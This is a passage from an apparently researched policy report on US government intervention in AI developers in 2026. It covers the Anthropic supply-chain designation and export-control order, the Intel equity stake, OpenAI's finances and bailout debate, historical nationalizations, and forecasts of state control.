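Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It said no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

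Kelley (2026) reports in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* that more than thirty people from industry and universities signed a letter against the order. The signatories cited international competition and the need to repair vulnerable networks. By mid-August, the administration had lifted the ban, which ChinaTechNews describes as brief.

Anthropic said it would support a law that let officials block unsafe models through a fair, transparent process based on technical facts, but that this order met none of those conditions. Its earlier handling of Mythos had also helped the government's case. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that withholds a model as too dangerous for general release has already accepted the main premise for state control.

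### Government access before release

Also in June, Trump issued an executive order on government access to new models, after the administration had withdrawn an earlier version in late May. According to The Cairo Review, the order rejected a licensing system and created a voluntary 30-day process in which developers can let officials test a model before its release. The testing is classified, and the government promises confidentiality.

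Anthropic says it spent the weeks before Fable 5's launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government and others, but this kind of cooperation did not stop the Commerce Department from ordering it to cut off foreign users after the launch. Early access gives officials information about a model, but it does not establish who may release the model or what standard it must meet.

The process soon began to look less voluntary. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believed the government expected early access whether or not the rules required it. In August the administration told executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers that it would review new models. Officials wanted to ensure that nobody could use them to make biological weapons or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The policy exempts open models, which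 users can customize. Many of these come from Chinese companies. One executive told ChinaTechNews that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

Officials have said much less in public about taking over a developer. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and interprets it as early contingency planning. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was more immediate, but it concerned the terms on which Anthropic supplied Claude and would not have changed who owned the company.

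### The order to contractors and the position late in 2026

In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software in their weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk losing all their Pentagon business. ChinaTechNews reports that within a month the contractors learned they could ignore the instruction for now.

The Pentagon kept the designation itself. In early June it refused to reconsider the designation, according to MLex. In early September, after Lin's ruling, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

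On November 16 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the Washington case as ongoing, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. Lin's ruling went against the broader measures, including Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

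### Comparison with the historical takeovers

The five facts used to compare the historical cases were different for the designation and the export-control order:

| | Supply-chain designation | June export-control order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic refused to accept all lawful uses | Officials learned of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| Legal instrument | Two procurement laws | An export-control directive |
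| Price | None, because the government acquired nothing | None, for the same reason |
| Who ran the operation | Anthropic | Anthropic, but the government decided who could use two models |
| How it ended | One court rejected it under one law and another upheld it under the other; still in dispute in mid-November | The administration lifted it by mid-August |

The government's motive fits the strategic-asset route. Anthropic was not in financial trouble, and the government would have had no reason to act if Claude and Mythos had not mattered to security. But the designation was not a takeover. The Pentagon failed to get the control it wanted over how it could use Claude because Anthropic kept both limits. The government took over S. A. Woods's arms factory in 1942 after the company defied it, but it responded to Anthropic's refusal in 2026 by trying to stop using the company's product.

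The export-control order came closer to a takeover. It applied to two named models from one company, and the government published no general standard that other developers could follow. While it lasted, officials controlled who could use the company's best models, which is one of the most important decisions an AI developer makes. Canada had similar control over Eldorado's uranium in 1943, before it expropriated the company. The American order was also quicker and cheaper than a seizure, because Anthropic complied the same day and the government did not have to pay for a company or run one.

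The Pentagon could punish Anthropic over Claude without much harm to itself because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and an official told ChinaTechNews that the department had recently put a Google model into use within four days of its commercial release. NSA officials did not think they could replace Mythos so easily, and the agency kept using it despite the ban. If the military needed a model that no competitor could match, excluding its developer would hurt the government too much to be a credible threat, and officials would have more reason to try compulsion.

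## OpenAI, Intel and the prospect of a bailout

Anthropic was growing fast when the Pentagon tried to exclude it, and was financially strong enough to refuse the government's terms. Intel was much weaker in August 2025, when the Trump administration took about a tenth of its shares. OpenAI is somewhere between the two. Its revenue has nearly tripled in a year, but its losses exceed its revenue, and it relies on investors to cover them.

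### How Intel's grants became shares

Intel lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and another $3.7 billion in the first half of 2025, according to PBS. It had missed the shift to mobile devices and then fallen behind Nvidia and AMD in AI. But *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, points out that Intel was the only US-based company that could make advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan made more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips.

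The Biden administration had promised Intel up to $11 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Intel had received only about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration put the rest on hold to renegotiate, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). In August, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House on August 11, and Trump later said he had asked for 10 percent of the company at that meeting.

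About a week later David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, offered to release $8.9 billion of the grants in return for the shares. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes Intel's internal notes, which came out in a shareholder's lawsuit. Shapiro warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. In its minutes, the board called the proposed terms unattractive. The directors approved the deal two days later.

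Intel announced the terms on August 22. The money consisted of $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to supply chips to the military. The government received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9 percent of the company. It received no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also gave up its right to reclaim some of the earlier $2.2 billion or to share in the resulting profits.

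Whether the government paid for the shares depends on whether the grants count as payment. Trump said the United States had paid nothing for stock worth about $11 billion. Fortune (2025) quotes his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, describing the grants as the price: "We should get an equity stake for our money." Trump's account is closer to the truth because Intel had already won the grants, though the company got its cash sooner and with fewer conditions.

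The stake has been profitable but volatile. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts its value at about $61 billion at Intel's record closing price in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. Intel's shares fell 29 percent on October 30 alone. Even after that drop, the stake was worth 2.75 times the $8.9 billion in grants.

### Why the government wanted a stake

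The administration called the Intel stake a matter of national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*. CSIS agrees that it was "not a bailout but a proactive investment". One of the terms supports this view. The government received a warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. An investor who cared only about profit would not have wanted that condition, because it discourages Intel from selling its factories.

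The administration has also taken stakes in companies that were not in trouble. In May 2026 it took shares in nine developers of quantum computers, including IBM (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The administration would therefore probably have wanted part of a healthy Intel too, which puts the case closer to the strategic-asset route than to a rescue. Intel's weakness still mattered because a richer company could have refused the terms and gone without the grants.

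A passive holding of 9.9 percent is not a takeover, but Sandler argues in *State Capitalism in America* that the government has much more influence over such companies than its small stakes suggest. The government used this influence at Intel before it owned any shares, because it controlled money the company needed, as it had at General Motors.

Sandler also argued that the Commerce Department had no explicit authority to buy shares in listed companies, and predicted a lawsuit. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has since sued the department and Intel's board, and accuses the board of giving in to extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the deal. A judge was due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

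### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI does not publish accounts, so most figures come from documents and remarks that investors and insiders have passed to reporters. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, sets them beside those of Anthropic, which disclosed its results when it prepared to sell shares to the public:

| Billions of dollars | OpenAI, second quarter 2026 | OpenAI, third quarter 2026 | Anthropic, third quarter 2026 |
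|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −10.1 | −10.9 | about +2.5 |
| Adjusted margin | −150% | −109% | 15% |

The two companies count revenue differently, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. The adjusted figures also leave out some costs. OpenAI's figure excludes $2.6 billion in stock paid to employees, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that included, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in three months.

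OpenAI's losses were shrinking relative to its sales, but then its sales stopped growing. Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, that was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's target. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

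OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it planned, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅. It has cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised about $11 billion by early November. The full $20 billion would last about six months at the rate forecast for 2027, not counting any cash left from earlier rounds.

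OpenAI has also promised to spend far more than it earns. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, though not all of the deals were binding. A few months later the company told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Even the lower figure is twelve times its current annualized revenue.

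None of this means that bankruptcy is close. Investors in the current round value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and OpenAI can pay its bills as long as it can sell shares at that price. But it has postponed its stock-market listing until 2027 and will need investors to stay confident until then. Penn Central similarly depended on its lenders' confidence to keep renewing its short-term loans, although OpenAI's shareholders cannot demand their money back.

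### Who would lose if OpenAI could not pay

OpenAI's shareholders would lose first. They include Microsoft, the Japanese investor SoftBank and OpenAI's own nonprofit. OpenAI has raised most of its money by selling shares, so it owes relatively little to banks. Its largest obligations are to the companies that supply its computing power.

Companies such as Oracle build data centers, often with borrowed money, because OpenAI has promised to rent them. If OpenAI stopped paying, these suppliers would still owe their lenders. They could rent the machines to another AI developer, but perhaps at a much lower price if the whole industry was in trouble. Chipmakers would lose future orders, and so would the builders and power companies that serve data centers.

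Share prices gave some indication of these links on December 4, when investors learned that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. According to 卓 and 陈 (2026), in *钱”途未卜？*, Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 percent, the Nasdaq index fell 2.4 percent, and shares in energy companies and construction contractors also fell. Senators had also just questioned Nvidia's chief executive harshly, which caused some of the fall. Intel's shares dropped too, so the federal government, as an Intel shareholder, is already among the investors who would lose money if OpenAI failed.

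### The "backstop" dispute

In early November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the borrowing needed to build AI data centers. She described it as a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen", according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025).

A government guarantee makes a loan cheaper by moving the risk of default to taxpayers. If lenders would charge 9 percent on a $10 billion loan for a data center, but only 5 percent with the guarantee, the borrower would save $400 million a year.

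Critics attacked the idea online, and Friar withdrew it. She said she had meant only that the private sector and government should both help build industrial capacity. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading AI developer failed, others would take its place.

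In a letter to the White House on October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, server makers and suppliers of electrical-grid equipment. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in its supply chain. Altman's denial covered guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers, so it did not contradict the letter. But OpenAI would have benefited from cheaper equipment and data centers even if the money had gone to other companies.

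Tax credits and guarantees create different risks for the public. A tax credit costs the government a known share of what a company spends, and the government owes nothing more if the company fails. The cost of a guarantee depends on whether the borrower survives, so the government might earn a fee, as it did with Lockheed, or lose almost the full amount of the loan.

### Proposals for public shares in AI companies

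In 2026 the debate turned to giving the public a share of the AI companies' gains. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which would make Americans "a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg links the remark to growing unease about AI among Trump's voters.

OpenAI had raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier. On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company, and that the government might take 5 percent of other AI developers. Deutscher valued the OpenAI stake at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March funding round. It would be worth $62.5 billion at the valuation in the company's current round. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might have needed an act of Congress.

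Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have 50 percent. A company issuing new shares to the state would have to increase its share count by about 5.3 percent to give it a 5 percent stake, but would have to double the count to give it half, which would halve every existing owner's stake. At OpenAI's current valuation, half the company would be worth $625 billion.

The other main difference is consent. A company can give away its own shares if its board and investors agree. If Congress ordered companies to hand over half their shares, the owners would probably demand just compensation, and the government might answer that the measure was a tax. Half the shares might not give the government control of OpenAI, because its nonprofit appoints the whole board. If Congress wanted the public to run the company and not just share its profits, a law would also have to change that arrangement.

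These proposals fit neither route. OpenAI's revenue was growing when it made its offer, so the government was not rescuing it, and the stated aim was to share the gains from AI rather than to meet a security need. The offer is more like the Tennessee Valley Authority's purchase of private power plants, which also served a public purpose other than rescue or defense. However, a 5 percent stake without special rights would not be a takeover.

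Even so, a small stake could make a takeover by either route more likely. If the company got into trouble, officials would have to decide whether to save an investment they had presented to voters as their own. The terms might also include a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel, which lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions. A similar share in an AI developer could let officials block a sale or stop the release of a model.

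It is also hard to know how voluntary such an offer is. The Financial Times published its report a day after the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic. AI companies had just seen how quickly officials could shut down a product, and Intel's experience suggested that refusing to share ownership might have consequences. But OpenAI first made its suggestion well before June 2026, so the export-control order cannot have been its original motive.

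### Arguments for and against public support

Supporters of federal stakes argue that American companies have to compete with foreign companies whose governments subsidize them. CSIS adds that public investment can attract private money, and that the government may make a profit. Its examples are chips, critical minerals and nuclear power, where projects take years and private investors often hold back.

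That argument is weaker for AI developers, because investors have been eager to fund them. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. Public support would be easier to justify in a financial panic, when even a developer with a sound business might be unable to raise money. Officials would then have to judge whether the business was sound, which the British government failed to do when it promised Rolls-Royce more aid in 1970.

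Brookings does not oppose public support for data centers, but concludes that any center built with it should be open to all customers on fair terms. It draws this lesson from the railroads. In the 1860s the federal government gave railroad companies land and 30-year loans, and required them to carry government freight cheaply. But it did not protect farmers in towns with only one railroad, who paid whatever the company charged. Congress did not create a regulator until 1887. An open-access rule would help smaller AI developers, but it would not reduce the public's losses if demand for computing collapsed.

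Opponents of a bailout want politicians to rule it out before anyone asks for one. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer warns that the AI boom increasingly resembles a speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare to refuse a bailout. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject the use of public funds for a bailout under any circumstances.

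Two members of that group, which monitors the executive branch, explain the political reasons in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026). They argue that the Obama administration lost public trust after 2008 because it seemed to rescue bankers and leave everyone else to cope. They think AI executives have learned from that crisis and are already preparing the case for their own rescue.

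An early refusal could also make a rescue less necessary. If lenders expect the government to save OpenAI, they will lend too cheaply and the company will take on more debt than it can afford. But the refusal will only work if lenders believe it. Edward Heath's government came to power promising not to save weak companies, then bought Rolls-Royce within eight months. A pledge to let OpenAI's shareholders lose everything would be more believable than a pledge never to spend public money, because the government could let the shareholders lose everything and still pay to maintain an essential service.

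The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that a bailout has already begun, but the measures it cites are more accurately called subsidies. *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* includes among its evidence tax credits for data centers, government help with export sales, and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft. These measures shift costs to the public. But the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and Microsoft was not about to collapse.

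### How an AI developer's bankruptcy would unfold

If investors refused to put more money into OpenAI, the company would still have several ways to avoid bankruptcy. It could stop training new models, which would save a lot of money but let competitors get ahead. It could sell shares at a much lower price. It could also ask its suppliers to accept shares instead of cash, and they might agree, since a bankrupt customer would pay them even less.

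The next possibility is a sale. Microsoft would be an obvious buyer because it has a license to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank might also be interested. Google or Anthropic would face antitrust objections, though courts sometimes allow a company to buy a competitor that would otherwise fail. A Persian Gulf fund could have enough money, but the federal government can review foreign investments and block those that threaten national security.

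If nobody bought the company in time, it would probably file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. The filing would stop most creditors from collecting their debts, and the company's managers would usually stay in charge. With the court's approval, they could drop contracts for computing power that the company no longer needed, much as Rolls-Royce's receiver dropped the Lockheed contract. The suppliers could claim damages, but they would wait with the other creditors and might receive only a fraction of what they were owed.

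OpenAI would still have to pay for the computers it used after filing for bankruptcy. At its third-quarter rate, it loses nearly $120 million a day, excluding stock compensation. It could cut that sharply by halting training, but it would probably still need a new loan within days. Courts encourage such loans by letting the new lender collect before older creditors. If no private lender would provide the loan, the government could, as it did during General Motors' bankruptcy.

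In a bankruptcy, the model weights would be part of the company's property, and the managers could sell them with the court's approval. A judge would mainly consider whether the sale got a good price for the creditors. Licensing copies to several buyers might bring in more money than selling the weights to one, but would make them harder to keep secret. Bankruptcy does not suspend the government's regulatory powers, so officials could still enforce export controls or block a foreign buyer. They would have more trouble preventing a theft if the company had laid off the people who guarded its systems.

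If OpenAI went bankrupt, its staff could leave much faster than a court could arrange a sale. Their shares would be almost worthless, and California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Bankruptcy law gives unpaid wages priority over most other debts, but only up to $17,150 per person, and it restricts the retention bonuses that a company can pay senior managers. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft within three days of his firing. Fewer might leave a bankrupt company, since these employees were loyal to Altman and had a job offer, but the episode shows how quickly a research team can organize a departure.

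Officials would therefore have to act before the staff left if they wanted a company that could still develop new models. If they wanted only to keep existing models running, they would have longer, because another company could run the weights on its own computers. Many customers could do without OpenAI's models by switching to Claude or Google's Gemini. The Pentagon could switch too, unless it relied on OpenAI for something that no competitor could match.

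Congress would struggle to act in time to save the research team. It took six months to approve the Lockheed guarantee after Rolls-Royce collapsed, and at its recent rate OpenAI would lose about $22 billion over the same period. The $1 billion that Congress has set aside under the Defense Production Act would cover little more than a week of those losses. Unless private lenders or a buyer stepped in first, the president would have to find other money or persuade OpenAI's suppliers to keep its computers running while Congress debated.

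## What the cases share and which route is likelier for AI

The table lists the main cases, starting with rescues, followed by the mixed case of Rolls-Royce, takeovers for war or security, and the recent American dealings with Intel and Anthropic.

| Case | Trigger | Instrument | Price | Operator | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak, 1971 | Passenger trains were losing money | Act of Congress that railroads could opt into | Railroads contributed $197 million | Public corporation | Still publicly owned |
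| Lockheed, 1971 | Banks stopped lending | Loan guarantee | Up to $250 million guaranteed | Lockheed | Ended in 1977 without a loss |
| Conrail, 1976 | Seven railroads were bankrupt | Reorganization act | $7.4 billion in all | New company | Share sale in 1987 |
| Chrysler, 1980 | Massive losses | Loan guarantee | $1.2 billion guaranteed | Chrysler, subject to a federal veto | Public profit on warrants in 1983 |
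| General Motors, 2009 | Collapse in car sales | Loans and shares | $49.5 billion | General Motors | Last shares sold in 2013 |
| Rolls-Royce, 1971 | Insolvency of a military supplier | Purchase from the receiver | £87.5 million, plus later aid | State-owned company with its own board | Share sale in 1987; golden share kept |
| US radio, 1917 | War | 1912 radio law, then purchases | Agreed prices for some stations | Navy | Navy kept the coastal stations it had bought |
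| US railroads, 1917 | Congestion in wartime | 1916 statute | Rent near prewar income | Existing officers under a federal director | Returned in 1920 |
| US telephones, 1918 | Strike threat; officials' wish for public ownership | Joint resolution | Guaranteed dividend and costs | Existing managers | Returned in 1919 |
| US aluminum, 1941 | Too little metal for aircraft | New federal plants | $705 million | Mostly Alcoa | Sold, leased or scrapped |
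| US war plants, 1941–45 | Mostly labor disputes | Seizure orders; 1943 act | Compensation case by case | Usually existing managers | Usually returned once work resumed |
| Eldorado, 1942–44 | Uranium for the bomb | Secret share purchases, then expropriation | More than $5 million | Existing managers at first | Privatized from 1988 |
| US fissionable material, 1946 | The bomb | Act of Congress | Compensation for the few owners | Contractors | Private ownership allowed in 1964 |
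| US steel, 1952 | Strike threat in wartime | Presidential order | None agreed | Company presidents | Supreme Court ended it after eight weeks |
| Intel, 2025 | Weakness of a vital chipmaker | Grants exchanged for shares | $8.9 billion in grants | Intel | Stake still held |
| Anthropic designation, 2026 | Refusal of contract terms | Procurement laws | None | Anthropic | Still in dispute |
| Anthropic export order, 2026 | Possible gap in a model's safeguards | Export-control directive | None | Anthropic, but officials decided who could use two models | Lifted after about three weeks |

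In nearly every case, the existing managers or a private contractor ran the business, because governments rarely employ people who know how to run a smelter or a telephone network. The Navy was the main exception, because it already had radio operators. Officials did remove individual executives who resisted them, as at Commercial Cable, or whom they blamed for a failure, as at General Motors.

How long a wartime takeover lasted depended largely on whether the state acquired the property. Washington in effect rented the railroads and telephones and gave them back within about two years, while Canada owned Eldorado for more than four decades. The aluminum plants are an exception because Congress wanted to use them to create competitors for Alcoa. Rescues lasted until investors would buy the company. That took about four years at General Motors and sixteen at Rolls-Royce, and it has never happened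 at Amtrak.

Every government in the table that seized solvent companies did so during a war. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act came in peacetime, but it outlawed a private industry that hardly existed.

### When governments stood aside

These cases were chosen because a government intervened, so they cannot show how often governments take over companies that are failing or that the state needs. A fair count would also include the companies that governments left alone.

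When WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, it carried a large share of the world's internet traffic and served many federal agencies. The bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time, but the government did not rescue the company. WorldCom kept its network running under court protection, and Verizon later bought it.

Iridium, a satellite telephone company, went bankrupt in 1999, and its operator prepared to let the satellites burn up in the atmosphere. The Pentagon used Iridium's phones, and in December 2000 it signed a two-year, $72 million contract that led private investors to buy the whole system for about $25 million. Like Rolls-Royce, Iridium was insolvent and militarily useful, but the government could keep it operating with a contract and did not have to take ownership.

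Governments also leave solvent strategic companies alone. SpaceX launches American astronauts and many military satellites. When President Trump quarreled with its founder, Elon Musk, in June 2025, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon urged him to seize the company, but Trump did not.

The table makes takeovers look more common than they are. WorldCom may be the closest precedent for a bankrupt AI developer, because it supplied digital infrastructure and had capable competitors.

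### How often the government controls major innovations

Starting from a list of technologies instead of takeovers avoids part of this problem. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. The list covers technologies with very wide uses, those that a scientific field had set out to create, and those with both civilian and military uses.

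An exploratory calculation counts how many projects on this list the US government controlled. The government counts as controlling a project if it could make at least half of the important decisions just before the technology was first successfully developed and deployed. Some totals are fractions because several parties shared some of the projects.

| Innovations | Number | Under US government control | Share |
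|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| In other years | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costly | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Because AI is expensive to develop, a second version of the calculation gives each costly innovation three times the weight of a cheaper one. This raises the overall rate to 31 percent. An innovation counts as costly if its development cost, as a share of the economy at the time, would equal more than $1 billion today.

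Critics object to how the list codes some cases. It gives the airplane a zero for government control because the Wright brothers worked privately, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman built aircraft for the government during the Second World War. It also gives a zero to the decoding of the human genome, which the government largely funded and directed. The entries also vary in scope, from nanotechnology as a whole to single laboratory techniques.

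The defense is that the labels are roughly right on average and that nobody knows which stage of AI development will be decisive. But the objection about the airplane is serious. The same labeling method would count AI as free of government control because academics invented neural networks decades ago, whatever happens to the companies that now build them. The samples are also so small that recoding one costly innovation would change that group's rate from 38 percent to 25 or 50.

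These rates cannot show whether a rescue or a seizure is more likely, because they measure who controlled a technology when it first worked, not whether a company changed hands. The atomic bomb counts as government control, though the United States had no bomb company to take over. The rates leave out the rescue of Rolls-Royce because jet engines were already decades old by then. A more relevant figure for AI would be how often a government took control after private companies had taken the lead, but the list does not give it. The rates do suggest that expense and international rivalry make government control more common.

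### Would an AI developer need a rescue?

OpenAI is the most obvious candidate for a bailout, because its losses exceed its revenue and it has promised its suppliers far more than it earns. Investors have also become more cautious. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target* reports that the company sought a $1.5 trillion valuation but settled for $1.25 trillion. Its rival Anthropic's record stock-market debut in November did not revive enthusiasm for the sector, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

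But private investors still have plenty of money for AI. Anthropic's listing and a private sale of shares alongside it brought in $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is more than twice what the government put into General Motors. The buyers in the private sale were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies. Such companies have a strong interest in keeping a large customer in business, and they could probably save one developer that failed alone. But a slump across the industry would hurt them too, and in a general panic they might be unable to save anyone.

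Foreign money is another alternative to a bailout. According to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026), investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American firm Coatue are leading OpenAI's current round. If OpenAI became desperate for money and a Gulf state offered to buy control, American officials might block the sale on security grounds. They would then be under pressure to find the money elsewhere, which would turn a purely financial problem into a mixed case.

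A government also has less reason to save a company that others can replace. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on connecting their software to language models, nearly twice OpenAI's share. OpenAI leads among consumers, who can switch to another chatbot in minutes. Models lose their advantage quickly as the cost of matching them falls. jhallard, who worked at a frontier AI developer, expects a leading model to fall behind commercial rivals within three months and thinks it may be worse within a year than models that skilled hobbyists can run themselves.

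News that OpenAI's sales had stalled came out on December 4. Anthropic's shares rose 11 percent that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The rise fits this view, since investors may have expected Anthropic to win OpenAI's customers. But one day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had been listed for two weeks.

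If a panic spread, the government might not rescue an AI developer. The companies that borrowed to build data centers, and their lenders, could do more damage to the wider economy by failing than the developer would. Officials could guarantee those companies' debts and let the developer's shareholders lose everything.

### Security reasons for a takeover

The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington toward harder measures. A model might cross a widely recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology. Officials might learn of a major advance too late. The military might come to depend on particular models. Or China might make a breakthrough that threatened the American lead.

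Two of these have partly happened. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, and the National Security Agency did not want to give up the model. Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the agency to help with operations against Chinese networks. The government has still not tried to buy or seize the company.

Staff are a less familiar obstacle to going further than price and law. jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its objections to certain military work. At first everyone stays, but people stop working late and start documenting every decision to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and the company has to reorganize several teams. Investors see a new political risk and pay less for the shares, so the company struggles to meet its contracts for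 computing power. The government steps in with loan guarantees, demands board seats in return, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

In this scenario, the government first pressures the company as a strategic asset and later rescues it, a warning that one route can lead into the other. The real Anthropic did not follow that path in 2026. Private investors valued it at $965 billion in June, after the Pentagon had blacklisted it, and the stock market valued it at about $1.5 trillion in November. But this was a mild test, because a court blocked many of the government's measures within weeks and nobody forced Anthropic to retrain a model.

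The historical evidence is mixed on whether staff would accept government control. Leading physicists joined the Manhattan Project willingly because they feared a German bomb, and AI researchers might also accept government control in a major war. They would be less likely to accept it in a dispute over contract terms.

Their bargaining power may also shrink. jhallard points out that every leading developer is trying to automate its research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, whereas one run by 15 executives and a largely automated laboratory would be more like an ordinary defense contractor. A government could therefore wait until coercion became easier.

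The best argument against a seizure is that the government can get most of what it wants more cheaply. An export order cut off two models within hours and cost the Treasury nothing. Officials can also pressure the few cloud companies whose machines the developers rent, and these companies could presumably help enforce an order.

Ownership would also let a government decide what a developer trains next, or combine several developers' computers and staff in one project. A government might need that power if it wanted to build superhuman AI before China, but not if it only wanted to use the best model or keep it from foreigners.

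### What forecasters expect

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some form of project to build superhuman AI, because officials would not leave such power to a start-up. He suggested that the companies might work for the government much as defense contractors do, so the project would not have to involve formal nationalization.

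Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, developed his idea and a similar one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei into a scenario they call the US National Project. They list it among the most likely paths, though they oppose it. They argue that light regulation of private developers cannot last, because governments will become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. That is a reason to expect more state control, but it leaves open whether the control will include ownership.

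In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke expected officials to combine many smaller powers and to nationalize developers only as a last resort. They argued that American policymakers generally trust private competition and that companies such as Google have closely integrated their AI laboratories with the rest of their business. Critics answered that these obstacles would not matter much if officials came to believe that superintelligence could decide the country's fate. Cheng and Katzke replied that it was unclear what ownership would add if the government already controlled the uses that affect security, and that officials' beliefs would take years to change.

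The Cairo Review also predicts gradual escalation. The government would first gather information through reports and tests, then require permission for some training runs and releases, and then bring developers into classified work and give them priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

Events up to December 2026 fit the gradual view better than Aschenbrenner's, though his deadline has not yet passed. The government already tests new models, has stopped the distribution of two, and uses others in classified systems. But these steps did not follow the order that The Cairo Review describes, since classified use began in 2024, before the government had any power over releases.

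Anthropic's share price is a limited guide to the chance of a takeover. Investors who bought at $83 knew about the blacklisting and the June order, so they evidently did not expect the government to take the company without paying. But they might have paid the same price even if they thought a takeover with full compensation was likely, because it would cost shareholders little.

### China's preference for steering

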